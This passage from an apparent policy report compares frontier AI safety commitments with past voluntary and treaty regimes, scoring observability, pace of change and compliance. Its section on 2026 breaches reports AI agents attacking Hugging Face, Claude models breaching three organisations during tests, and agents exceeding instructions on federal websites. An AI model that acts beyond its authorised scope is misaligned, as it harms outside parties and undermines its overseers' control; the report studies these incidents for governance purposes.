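| Required equipment | Inspectors in any port or during construction | Prosecution, or detention in port |

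Detention was a powerful sanction because a tanker in port earns nothing. An owner who skipped the equipment would risk detention at every port the ship visited for the rest of its working life.

### How much the tanker comparison proves

Mitchell (1994) found that, despite the cost, owners complied far more often with the equipment standards than with the discharge limits. In chapter titles in a book from the same year, Mitchell calls discharge limits "a failed strategy" and equipment standards "a successful strategy".

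Both rules covered the same countries and the same industry, so neither national character nor industry structure can explain the gap. Low cost can't explain the equipment rules' success either, because the tanks cost $5 million per ship. Few owners would have spent that much on tanks that earned them nothing, so it is also unlikely that governments had simply signed a treaty requiring what companies would have done anyway.

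However, the two sets of rules differed in more than observability. Mitchell's article credits the equipment rules with greater transparency, but also with stronger and more credible sanctions, lower costs for governments, and a design that prevented violations as well as deterring them. Any port could also enforce them without waiting for the flag state. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, adds that leadership had passed from the United Kingdom to the United States, which cared more about the issue and had more power over other countries. Some of the equipment rules' success may therefore reflect fear of the United States.

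These advantages depended partly on observability. A port can detain a ship that lacks a required tank much more easily than it can punish a discharge that happened a thousand miles away. The tanker comparison is therefore good evidence that observability works when combined with a sanction, but weaker evidence that it works alone. Prevention mattered too. *Heterogeneities at Two Levels* (Mitchell, 1994) concludes that the successful rules prevented most violations and deterred the rest.

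The compliance rates given here are estimates based on Mitchell's findings, not Mitchell's own figures. The estimate for the equipment rules is 95 percent, with a range of 90 to 100, because a tanker without the equipment would have struggled to trade. For the discharge limits it is 40 percent, with a range of 20 to 60. Oil companies carrying their own cargo gained from keeping the residue, so some of them probably complied, whereas the oil that independent owners saved mostly benefited someone else. It is much more certain that compliance was higher for the equipment rules than how much higher it was.

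### What outsiders can see of frontier AI

Anyone can read a developer's safety framework. Most leading developers also publish system cards, reports that describe a new model's abilities and the tests it went through. Outsiders find it harder to judge whether the tests were thorough, although they run some of their own, as AISI did on Claude Fable 5. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists government AI safety institutes already operating in the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel.

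Outsiders can see little of how developers train models and use them internally. The public knows that OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 because OpenAI announced it. If a developer should have paused but did not, it would have had no pause to announce, and the public might not have found out.

The yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough measure of how much companies disclose. It scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do, and what happens after release. Stanford HAI reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Changes in which developers the index covers may explain part of the fall.

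In 2025 IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Signing the Seoul commitments evidently did not make a company unusually open. The eight of the 13 developers that had signed also averaged 40. Excluding IBM, whose models are not among the most capable, the signatories averaged 32.

The detailed scores roughly follow the expected order, with documents near the top. Developers scored highest for disclosures about safeguards after release, earning 75 percent of the available points on average. They earned 69 percent for acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, and 67 percent for policies on how models should behave. Scores were lower for monitoring after release (43 percent), risks (32 percent) and computing power (26 percent). Because the index measures disclosure, a company with a low score may still behave well.

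The same caution applies to promises that companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored 16 companies on them. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own published material showed that it had kept that part of the promise by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

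The 16 companies did much worse on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent across its three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI and Nvidia, which have also signed the Seoul commitments.

A company with a zero may still have protected its weights. Wang and colleagues point out that security is a legitimate reason for saying little, and that some companies may have kept promises without publishing evidence. Some of the companies also hardly develop models themselves. The result still matters because outsiders cannot tell a careful company that stays silent from a careless one.

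### How quickly breaches surfaced in 2026

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems show how long a breach can take to become public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage. OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

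Anthropic's case took longer to become public. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that began at least three months earlier, in April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer.

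In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer traced it to its own agents. A breach that harms somebody outside the company may therefore surface even if the developer misses it. But most breaches of the Seoul commitments would have no such victim. If a developer skipped a test during training, or kept using a model internally after it had crossed a risk threshold, nobody outside the company would have a reason to investigate until something went wrong.

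The known incidents are therefore a biased sample. Those breaches took days to months to come out, but we can't infer from them how many others have stayed hidden. Public incident counts have the same weakness as the count of illegal discharges. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, but the database favours English-language media and prominent cases.

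### Making conduct visible

Outside auditors are the most direct remedy. They can examine security arrangements, internal uses and test records that a company has good reason not to publish, then report only whether it kept its promise. The precedents are mixed. INPO's members have good records, but the auditors chemical companies chose for themselves made no discernible difference. Who selects the auditor and what the auditor may see probably matter more than whether there is one.

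Employees already see much of what auditors would have to ask for. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for them to report a skipped test or a misleading system card, and it works between inspections too. But it depends on someone recognising a breach and being willing to risk their career to report it. Vague commitments make breaches harder to recognise and report, for example when a threshold has not been defined.

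Records of computing use would help most with monitoring training. A large training run occupies many chips for weeks, and when a developer rents them, the cloud company has its own records. An inspector could compare these with the developer's records to check whether a promised pause had happened. The records would not show whether the model was dangerous or whether anybody had tested it. A developer that owns its data centres would also keep its own log, as a ship's crew does. Penalties for false entries, like those in the Royal Caribbean case, would make such a log more trustworthy.

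Regulators could also borrow the clean-tank test, which treated missing evidence as a sign of guilt. Under a similar rule for AI, they would presume that a developer had not assessed a model unless the developer could produce a test record dated before the release. Outsiders would then not have to prove that a test never took place, which is almost impossible.

Equipment has a less exact equivalent in AI. An auditor could confirm that a developer has cut its training systems off from the internet or installed classifiers to block dangerous requests. But an engineer can change software settings within minutes of the auditor leaving, while a shipowner cannot secretly remove a ballast tank. Checks on AI safeguards would have to be continuous, or at least unannounced, to be as useful as an inspection in port.

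### Scores

For frontier AI, the score at each date is the average of four duties.

| Duty | What outsiders can see | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Company reports, and outside tests of some models | 2 | 3 |
| Holding back a risky model | What the company releases, but little of what it keeps in-house | 2 | 2 |
| Assessing risks during training and internal use | Almost nothing unless the company reports it or somebody outside is harmed | 1 | 1 |
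| Securing model weights | General descriptions from some companies | 1 | 1 |

The averages, 1.5 and 1.75, both round to 2. Outside testing has improved since 2024, but it covers the part of the work that was already easiest to see.

The scores for past regimes are provisional, except those in the tanker rows. INPO's inspectors come from the industry but not from the company they inspect, so they count as outsiders here.

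| Row | Score | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 | 3–5 | Few factories to watch, and air measurements as a check on the total |
| Tanker equipment rules | 5 | 4–5 | Inspection in any port and during construction |
| Tanker discharge limits | 2 | 1–3 | Patrols over a small part of the sea, and inspectors with little reason to look |
| Breast-milk substitutes code | 3 | 2–4 | Much promotion is public, but few countries monitored it routinely |
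| INPO | 5 | 4–5 | Regular inspections of plants at work, though the public never sees the marks |
| Responsible Care | 1 | 1–2 | Members graded themselves |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 2 | 1–3 | The industry supplied its own emissions figures |
| European carmakers' agreement | 5 | 4–5 | Official figures for the emissions of new cars |
| DNA synthesis screening | 2 | 1–3 | Firms screen in private, though they keep records |
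| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 2 | 1–2 | Some company reports on testing, and little else |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 2 | 1–3 | More outside testing, but training and security still mostly hidden |

Of the eight rows with conduct rates, the four that score 4 or 5 for observability average 90 percent, compared with about 48 percent for the four that score 3 or less. The carmakers' case shows that visibility is not enough, because everyone could see that they were falling behind, but they were not fined. Chipmakers had a low observability score but a rate of 100 percent, perhaps entirely because their promise was cheap to keep. Low observability also makes that rate less certain, since the evidence for it came from the chipmakers themselves.

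## Pace of technical change

A rule that suits one product may fit the next badly. A company's promise to test for a particular danger protects people less once new products can do harm in other ways.

When technology changes quickly, a company also loses more by delaying a release. If it expects to lead its market for 18 months, holding a product back for two months uses up a ninth of that lead. If leads last only three months, the same delay uses up two-thirds. The cost of compliance, *C* in the inequality, therefore rises with the pace of change even if the promise stays the same.

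Technical change can also make compliance cheaper. A factory that replaces its machines every few years can switch to a cleaner model at little extra cost, while one with machines built to last 30 years has to rebuild or scrap them. The tools for meeting commitments may also improve along with the product.

### Counting generations

We can compare industries by how many product generations pass between revisions of a rule. A generation ends when a clearly better product or process becomes the industry's standard. If that happens every two years and the rule changes every six, three generations pass between revisions.

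An industry scores 5 if less than one generation of technology passes between revisions of its rules, 3 if two or three pass, and 1 if more than five do. The score is the same whether a revision loosens or tightens a rule. It also doesn't reflect how a rule is worded, though a cap on emissions still makes sense after a factory changes its process, while a list of approved machines may not.

Governments updated the Montreal Protocol much faster than the industry changed its technology. They adopted it in 1987 and amended it in 1990, 1992, 1997 and 1999, or every three years on average. CFCs had been the standard refrigerants for about half a century, and the main replacements each lasted a decade or more. If a generation lasts ten years, an average of 0.3 generations passed between amendments. The next amendment came in 2016, after a gap of less than two generations. Governments could also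 speed up the phase-out of chemicals already listed without waiting for countries to ratify an amendment.

### Screening DNA orders

Gene synthesis has changed much faster than refrigeration. A customer sends a company a DNA sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the American engineering-biology research group EBRC, recounts that a Guardian reporter managed to order a segment of smallpox DNA in 2006.

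Three years later, Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Members promise to check customers, keep records, and compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens. If an order raises concern, the company looks into the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill it.

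The consortium's five founders said they had about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. People have repeated that figure ever since, but *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), from the research institute RAND, describes it as unverified. RAND cites an estimate that five large companies, all consortium members, earn 45 to 50 percent of the industry's revenue. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. There are now roughly 200 makers of gene-length DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP, so members are probably a small minority by number.

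DNA synthesis has become far cheaper. IFP reports that the DNA for one virus genome cost researchers $300,000 in 2002 and would now cost less than $1,000. Comparing a sequence with a database costs little, but checking a customer takes longer because somebody has to look up the person's employer and publications. A study that IFP cites put the cost of a customer check by a human reviewer at $14.04.

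For a customer who places one typical order of $70 to $210, that check costs 7 to 20 percent of the sale. It would have been 1 percent of a $1,400 order. Falling prices therefore made screening a heavier burden, even if the check cost no more than before. Regular customers spread the cost over many orders, so new and occasional customers are the most expensive to screen per order.

More recent technology has instead reduced the cost of compliance. The same study found that an AI-assisted check cost $1.18, or 0.6 to 1.7 percent of a typical order, and was at least as accurate. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) also credits free and open-source tools with reducing that cost.

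Even a small cost matters when margins are thin and competitors can avoid it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of a company that screens orders, says that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that providers who skip it may win the business.

Desktop synthesisers print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so there may be no order for a provider to screen. In that case, a promise to screen mail orders does not prevent misuse. Few laboratories have a desktop synthesiser today, but IFP expects the machines to spread and to make longer sequences. It also reports that nobody works full-time on securing them.

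### Government rules up to 2026

The US health department issued its first guidance for DNA providers in 2010 and finished revising it in 2023. The consortium updated its own protocol in 2017, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Both sets of rules were voluntary.

In April 2024 the White House made the screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding. Scientists with federal grants could buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the new framework. According to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), a provider had to sign a statement that it complied, which is a paper duty, and screen its orders, which is a conduct duty. A provider that stopped complying had to tell its federally funded customers within 72 hours.

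In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which had not been in place for long. It had included a stricter standard, due to start on 13 October 2026, requiring providers to look for sequences with dangerous functions even if they do not resemble a listed pathogen. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised.

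A replacement DNA screening policy came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It is tougher, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit NTI. Suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will also test the suppliers. A grant recipient can immediately lose its funding for violations and become ineligible for up to five years.

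The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover private buyers, and NIST may not receive the funding its work depends on. New desktop machines must refuse any job that a verified system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science news report, points out that machines already in laboratories are exempt. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange these machines but do not have to.

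The government must review the policy at least every four years, which may be too slow. A day after the policy was released, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances in the previous six months already called for changes in screening strategy. They work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds DNA security.

Since 2009 the gene synthesis industry has added synthesis on silicon chips and with enzymes to its older chemical methods, and some of the newer machines fit on a desk. Using a rough estimate of about six years per generation, the consortium's protocol went 1.3 generations without an update and the government's guidance went 2.2. Gene synthesis scores 3 because Gammack says the common protocol draws on the government's guidance. Averaging the two gaps would favour a 4.

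Washington has revised its rules much faster since 2023, but this has not made them easier to follow. A company that prepared for the October 2026 standard had no guidance on how to meet it, and the policy changed three weeks later.

### How many providers keep the promise

Companies must adopt the consortium's protocol to be members, so 100 percent of members have adopted it on paper. EBRC reported in 2022 that companies also had to show when they joined that they could screen, but did not have to show it again.

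The conduct rate is much less certain. RAND describes a global map of 1,000 companies, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. Nobody knows what most of the others do, so the share that screens could be anywhere from 7 to 98 percent. Of the 85 companies whose practice is known, 81 percent screen. This is not a compliance rate, because many of the 85 may never have joined the consortium. It may also be too high, because companies that screen are more likely to publicise it.

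Audits suggest that screening is often not good enough. For 2024 and 2025, EBRC planned independent tests of how providers check sequences and customers and how they follow up. IFP reports that several studies, most unpublished for security reasons, found current screening inadequate against determined buyers. It also reports that some companies that claim to screen do it poorly. Critics have disputed the methods of a public study from 2025.

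Sentinel Bio staff who favour mandatory screening wrote the IFP paper. Sentinel Bio also supported EBRC's tests and helped fund RAND's report, so these sources are not fully independent of one another. Outsiders cannot check the unpublished results.

For consortium members, 80 percent seems a reasonable working estimate of the conduct rate, with a range of 50 to 95 percent. They probably screen more often than the 85 companies on the map, but the audits are a reason not to count every company that screens as fully compliant.

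High compliance among members may still leave the public poorly protected. In a model IFP describes, raising the share of all providers that screen from 10 to 20 percent hardly reduces risk, because buyers can go to a provider that doesn't. The benefit rises quickly only once more than 50 to 60 percent screen. IFP also argues against publishing a list of companies that screen, since it would show buyers trying to evade screening which companies to avoid. Withholding the list makes the promise to screen harder for the public to check, but may make it more effective.

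### Measuring frontier AI

AI has no agreed definition of a product generation, so this section uses two measures of progress instead. One is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. If the 7.7-point gap between o1 and GPT-5 counts as a generation, a generation now takes about 6.6 months at that rate.

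METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Later estimates from AISI and Anthropic are closer to four months.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20 percent. It also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a level that Claude Mythos Preview had reached by May. If one doubling counts as a generation, four months is a reasonable estimate of its length, but it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

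A single model may keep the lead for a much shorter time. On 7 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both less than a week old, shared first place on the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and led the index by the end of the month. One change of leader is weak evidence, and a few points on an index may not matter to customers. But if leads often last three weeks, a model delayed by two months may never lead.

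Companies have revised their safety frameworks more slowly than this. The table counts full revisions and leaves out smaller updates.

| Company | First version | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, after 13 months | February 2026, after 16 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025, after 16 months | Rewrite announced in August 2026, after 16 months |
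| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025, after 9 months | September 2025, after 8 months |

Both rounds of revision average about 13 months. That is 2 generations by Epoch AI's index and 3.3 by METR's doublings, so frontier AI scores 3 at both dates. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up after April 2024, so it is fair to use the faster pace for May 2024, though few people could have known about the change then.

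Defining a generation differently would change the score. GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5, so counting only whole-number releases would give one generation per revision and a score of 4. Counting every notable release would give more than five generations per revision and a score of 1. The three companies in the table may also revise more often than other signatories.

Frontier AI avoids a lower score partly because each company can revise its own framework without outside approval. A developer can use this freedom to address a new danger or to drop a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Treaties change more slowly, but a government can hold a company to the old terms until new ones are agreed.

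### A threshold overtaken in 2026

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two main risk levels, High and Critical. On 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the company treated a model's cyber capabilities as High for the first time, which it called a precaution. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. OpenAI had announced in August that it would rewrite the framework following the attack on Hugging Face, but by September its models had also reached the framework's highest risk level.

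Thresholds are meant to prompt responses like OpenAI's limits on access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, so crossing one does not mean that the framework failed. But the framework had no level above Critical. GPT-6 Cyber has the same Critical rating as Astra, so the rating alone cannot show whether GPT-6 Cyber is more dangerous.

The harder part of adding another capability level is deciding what it should mean and designing a test for it before a model reaches it. OpenAI's first Critical rating for cyber came less than seven months after its first High rating, about half the usual time between framework revisions.

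### Why chipmakers coped with rapid change

Chipmakers met their commitment on PFC emissions despite rapid technical change, so pace alone does not decide compliance. They set their goal in 1999 and kept it until 2010, while a new manufacturing process arrived about every two years. The goal went 5.5 generations without a revision, which scores 1, yet they cut emissions by more than three times what they had promised.

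The manufacturers' goal was probably easier to keep up to date because it specified an amount of emissions. A new process might release more or less gas, but a tonne meant the same in 2010 as in 1999. New processes also required new equipment, so manufacturers had regular chances to install something cleaner.

Like the chipmakers' goal, Clause IV of the Seoul commitments asks for a result, keeping risk below a threshold, and leaves the method open. But AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne, and companies have to judge the result with tests that become less useful as models improve, as METR's tasks have. Developers replace their models often, which gives them frequent chances to build in better safeguards, but they can only take those chances if they know what the new model can do.

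### Scores

Scores for the regimes not discussed in this section are provisional.

| Row | Score | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 5 | 4–5 | About 0.3 generations between early amendments |
| Tanker equipment rules | 5 | 4–5 | Ships last for decades, and governments amended the rules within that time |
| Tanker discharge limits | 5 | 4–5 | The same ships and the same treaty |
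| Breast-milk substitutes code | 4 | 3–5 | Formula changed slowly, though ways of marketing it did not |
| INPO | 5 | 4–5 | Plants ran for decades while inspectors updated their standards |
| Responsible Care | 4 | 3–5 | Most chemical processes changed slowly |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 1 | 1–2 | About 5.5 generations under one goal |
| European carmakers' agreement | 4 | 3–5 | One or two model generations in ten years |
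| DNA synthesis screening | 3 | 2–4 | 1.3 generations between industry updates and 2.2 between government ones |
| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 3 | 1–4 | Two to three generations before the first revisions |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 3 | 1–4 | A similar gap before the next ones |

All nine past regimes have conduct rates. The seven with slow technical change (scores of 4 or 5 for pace) average 64 percent, while chipmakers and DNA providers, where change was faster (scores of 1 and 3), average 90 percent. If rapid change caused non-compliance, one would expect the opposite. Two industries are too few to show that rapid change helps compliance, and the rate for DNA providers is uncertain. But slow change did not secure compliance with the tanker discharge limits or the breast-milk substitutes code, where breaches were profitable and seldom punished.

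## Which past regimes frontier AI most resembles

No single feature separates the regimes with good compliance from those with bad compliance. Cost comes closest, but owners obeyed the expensive tanker rule and broke the cheaper one. The forecast for the Seoul commitments is therefore based on the regimes whose five scores, taken together, are closest to frontier AI's.

### The scores and rates together

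High scores favour compliance. The rates are percentages, with the plausible range of each conduct rate in parentheses.

| Row | Concentration | Substitutes | Cost | Observability | Pace | Paper rate | Conduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 100 | 99 (95–99) |
| Tanker equipment rules | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | 95 (90–100) |
| Tanker discharge limits | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | – | 40 (20–60) |
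| Breast-milk substitutes code | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 83 | 20 (0–50) |
| INPO | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 95 (82–100) |
| Responsible Care | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 30 (9–55) |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 100 | 100 (90–100) |
| European carmakers' agreement | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 100 | 71 (59–78) |
| DNA synthesis screening | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 100 | 80 (50–95) |
| Frontier AI, May 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | | |
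| Frontier AI, late 2026 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | | |

The tanker rows have no paper rate, because there is no good count of how many ships carried the required certificates and record books.

### Distance and weight

The distance between two industries is the mean absolute difference of their five scores:

*d* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄| + |*a*₅ − *b*₅|) / 5

Here *a* and *b* are the two industries' scores on each feature. Since scores run from 1 to 5, the distance runs from 0 for identical profiles to 4 for opposite ones. The weight of a past regime is

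*w* = 1 − *d*/4

so an identical regime would have a weight of 1 and an opposite one a weight of 0.

For the carmakers and frontier AI in May 2024, the differences are 0 for concentration, 1 for substitutes, 0 for cost, 3 for observability and 1 for pace. They add up to 5, which gives a distance of 1.0 and a weight of 0.75. The same calculation for the other rows produces this ranking:

| Rank | Row | Distance | Weight | Largest difference from frontier AI |
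|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1= | Breast-milk substitutes code | 0.6 | 0.85 | None above one point |
| 1= | DNA synthesis screening | 0.6 | 0.85 | Substitutes |
| 3 | European carmakers' agreement | 1.0 | 0.75 | Observability |
| 4 | Chipmakers' PFC goal | 1.2 | 0.70 | Cost and pace |
| 5= | Tanker discharge limits | 1.4 | 0.65 | Concentration |
| 5= | Responsible Care | 1.4 | 0.65 | Concentration |
| 7 | Montreal Protocol | 1.6 | 0.60 | Everything except concentration |
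| 8 | Tanker equipment rules | 1.8 | 0.55 | Concentration and observability |
| 9 | INPO | 2.2 | 0.45 | Observability |

Frontier AI most resembles the breast-milk substitutes code, DNA synthesis screening and the carmakers' agreement. In both infant formula and frontier AI, a few companies lead the market, keeping their promises reduces their sales, and they have few other products to make up the loss. DNA synthesis firms, like AI developers, do their checks in private, but a firm that turns away an order loses much less than a developer that loses its lead. The carmakers' promise was about as expensive to keep as the AI companies', but anyone could look up a new car's emissions.

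### The forecast for the Seoul commitments

One way to turn the ranking into a forecast is to take the range of rates among the three nearest regimes. The other is to take the weighted mean of the rates in all the rows. For conduct duties, the weighted rates add up to 408.15 and the weights to 6.05, so the mean is 67 percent.

| Duty | Range of the nearest three | Weighted mean of all rows with a rate |
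|---|---|---|
| Paper | 83–100 percent | 97 percent |
| Conduct | 20–80 percent | 67 percent |

For the 20 signatories, this means about 19 should have met a typical paper duty and about 13 a typical conduct duty, though the range for conduct is 4 to 16. These estimates are not based on the companies' own compliance record.

The forecast for adoption on paper is probably a little high. Joining INPO or the DNA consortium counted as adoption, but the Seoul signatories still had to write and publish something after signing. The 83 percent figure for the breast-milk substitutes code is also weak evidence, because it describes governments rather than companies.

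The conduct forecast of 67 percent is an average across duties that burden companies to very different degrees. Compliance should be higher than that for testing a model before release and lower for holding back a finished model.

It also mixes collective rates with individual ones. If a missed collective target counts as a broken promise, the carmakers would score 0 and the weighted mean would fall to 59 percent.

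The uncertainty in the past regimes' conduct rates matters more. The weighted mean is 52 percent if every rate is at the bottom of its range and 80 percent if every rate is at the top. Using frontier AI's late 2026 scores barely changes the result. The same three regimes are nearest, with DNA screening now alone in first place, and the weighted mean is 68 percent.

### Predicting the past regimes from one another

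If resemblance on the five features helps predict compliance, the method should work on regimes whose results are known. The test leaves out one row at a time and predicts its conduct rate from the others. When it leaves out one tanker rule, it also leaves out the other, because two rules for the same ships are not independent evidence. The baseline for comparison is the plain average of the same remaining rows, which ignores the features.

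| Row | Actual rate | Weighted prediction | Plain average | Range of its nearest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 99 | 68 | 66 | 71–95 |
| Tanker equipment rules | 95 | 70 | 71 | 30–95 |
| Tanker discharge limits | 40 | 69 | 71 | 30–95 |
| Breast-milk substitutes code | 20 | 76 | 76 | 71–99 |
| INPO | 95 | 70 | 67 | 40–99 |
| Responsible Care | 30 | 74 | 75 | 40–95 |
| Chipmakers' PFC goal | 100 | 65 | 66 | 30–80 |
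| European carmakers' agreement | 71 | 70 | 70 | 20–99 |
| DNA synthesis screening | 80 | 68 | 69 | 20–100 |

Where rows tied for third place, the range includes all of them.

Weighting by resemblance barely improves the predictions: the weighted predictions miss by 28.6 points on average, and the plain averages by 29.2. The mean of the nearest three cases does slightly better, missing by about 27 points. The range of the nearest three contains the actual rate in only five of the nine cases, even though most of these ranges are very wide.

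The weighted predictions all lie between 65 and 76 percent, while the actual rates range from 20 to 100 percent. This is partly because the formula gives INPO, the regime least like frontier AI, more than half as much weight as the most similar regimes. The 67 percent forecast for Seoul therefore differs little from the panel's unweighted average of 70 percent.

The errors are also lopsided. For the three regimes in which companies kept less than half of their promises, the weighted predictions were 29 to 56 points too high. If the Seoul commitments belong with those regimes, this method would have given little warning.

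### Changing the weights

Cost and observability have the strongest case for extra weight because they appear directly in the inequality that describes a company's decision. The table below shows the results with those two features counted double, then with equal weights and each feature dropped in turn.

| Version | Nearest rows | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five features equal | Breast-milk code and DNA screening, then carmakers | 67 |
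| Cost and observability doubled | Breast-milk code and DNA screening, then carmakers, chipmakers and tanker discharge limits tied | 67 |
| Without concentration | Breast-milk code and DNA screening, then tanker discharge limits and Responsible Care tied | 66 |
| Without substitutes | DNA screening, breast-milk code, carmakers | 67 |
| Without cost | DNA screening, breast-milk code, chipmakers | 68 |
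| Without observability | Breast-milk code and carmakers, then DNA screening | 68 |
| Without pace | Breast-milk code, DNA screening, then carmakers and chipmakers tied | 68 |

The top of the ranking mostly holds across versions. The breast-milk code and DNA screening are always among the three regimes nearest to frontier AI. The carmakers have third place to themselves only in the original version and when substitutes are dropped, and they lose it altogether when concentration or cost is dropped. They would also have to share it with the chipmakers if the chipmakers' promise scored 3 for cost instead of 4.

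The stable weighted mean is less reassuring than it looks, because a forecast that stays between 66 and 68 however the features change draws little information from them.

### Objections to the method

With only eight cases, a single regime can determine the result. Without the breast-milk code, the three nearest regimes would be DNA screening, the carmakers and the chipmakers. The forecast range would be 71 to 100 percent instead of 20 to 80, and the weighted mean would rise to 75 percent. The low end of the range therefore depends entirely on the breast-milk code, whose 20 percent rate is one of the least certain in the panel. More cases would help, but most industry pledges have no measured outcome. For now, the range is better treated as a set of precedents than as a confidence interval.

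**The features interact.** The inequality implies that how much each feature matters depends on the others, which adding up differences ignores. A company that saves money by keeping a promise will keep it whether or not anybody is watching, so observability should matter mainly when the promise is expensive to keep.

The panel fits this idea quite well. The three regimes that score 4 for cost have rates of 95, 99 and 100 percent. Of the other six, the two that are easy to observe have rates of 71 and 95 percent, and the four that are hard to observe have rates of 20, 30, 40 and 80 percent. Frontier AI belongs with those four, which average about 43 percent.

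Predicting each row from the others in its group gives an average error of 17 percentage points, against 29 for the plain average. But it is easy to find a rule that fits nine rows after seeing their rates, and two of the groups would be too small to rely on even if the rule had been chosen first. The main forecast remains 67 percent because equal weighting leaves less room for hand-picking. For readers convinced by the reasoning about cost and detection, a forecast closer to 43 percent is more reasonable.

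**The scores don't account for legal force.** Leaving out the legally binding regimes (the Montreal Protocol and both tanker rows) lowers the weighted mean to 64 percent. Also leaving out INPO, which is formally voluntary but backed by a federal regulator, lowers it to 60 percent. The drop is smaller than one might expect, mostly because the tanker discharge limits did badly even though they were law.

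**Rivalry between states is another objection.** A government that sees AI as a race may not want its companies to slow down, and may even press them to go faster. None of the past regimes seems to have faced quite this problem. It fits most naturally in the cost score, since rivalry makes losing a lead more damaging. But lowering frontier AI's cost score from 2 to 1 changes neither the three nearest regimes nor the 67 percent figure. The method has no good way to represent this objection, and the only available reply is that it is a reason to favor the lower half of the range.

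**Anyone scoring AI today knows what happened after Seoul and may unknowingly shade the May 2024 scores towards it.** The pace score uses later information because it counts the time until companies first revised their frameworks. However, the AI scores have little influence on the weighted mean, which is 66 percent with all five at the bottom of their ranges and 68 percent with all five at the top. Hindsight could bias the result more through the choice of regimes and the rougher estimates of their compliance rates.

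### Are famous regimes typical?

A panel of well-known cases may also be unrepresentative, which can be checked against larger samples. *Using regulation as a last resort* (2015), a report by the RSPB, one of Europe's largest conservation charities, scored 161 voluntary schemes on whether they met their targets, how ambitious those targets were and how many companies took part. Of the schemes it could assess on targets, 64 percent missed most of their targets or had compliance of 50 percent or less. Only three of the panel's nine rows have conduct rates that low.

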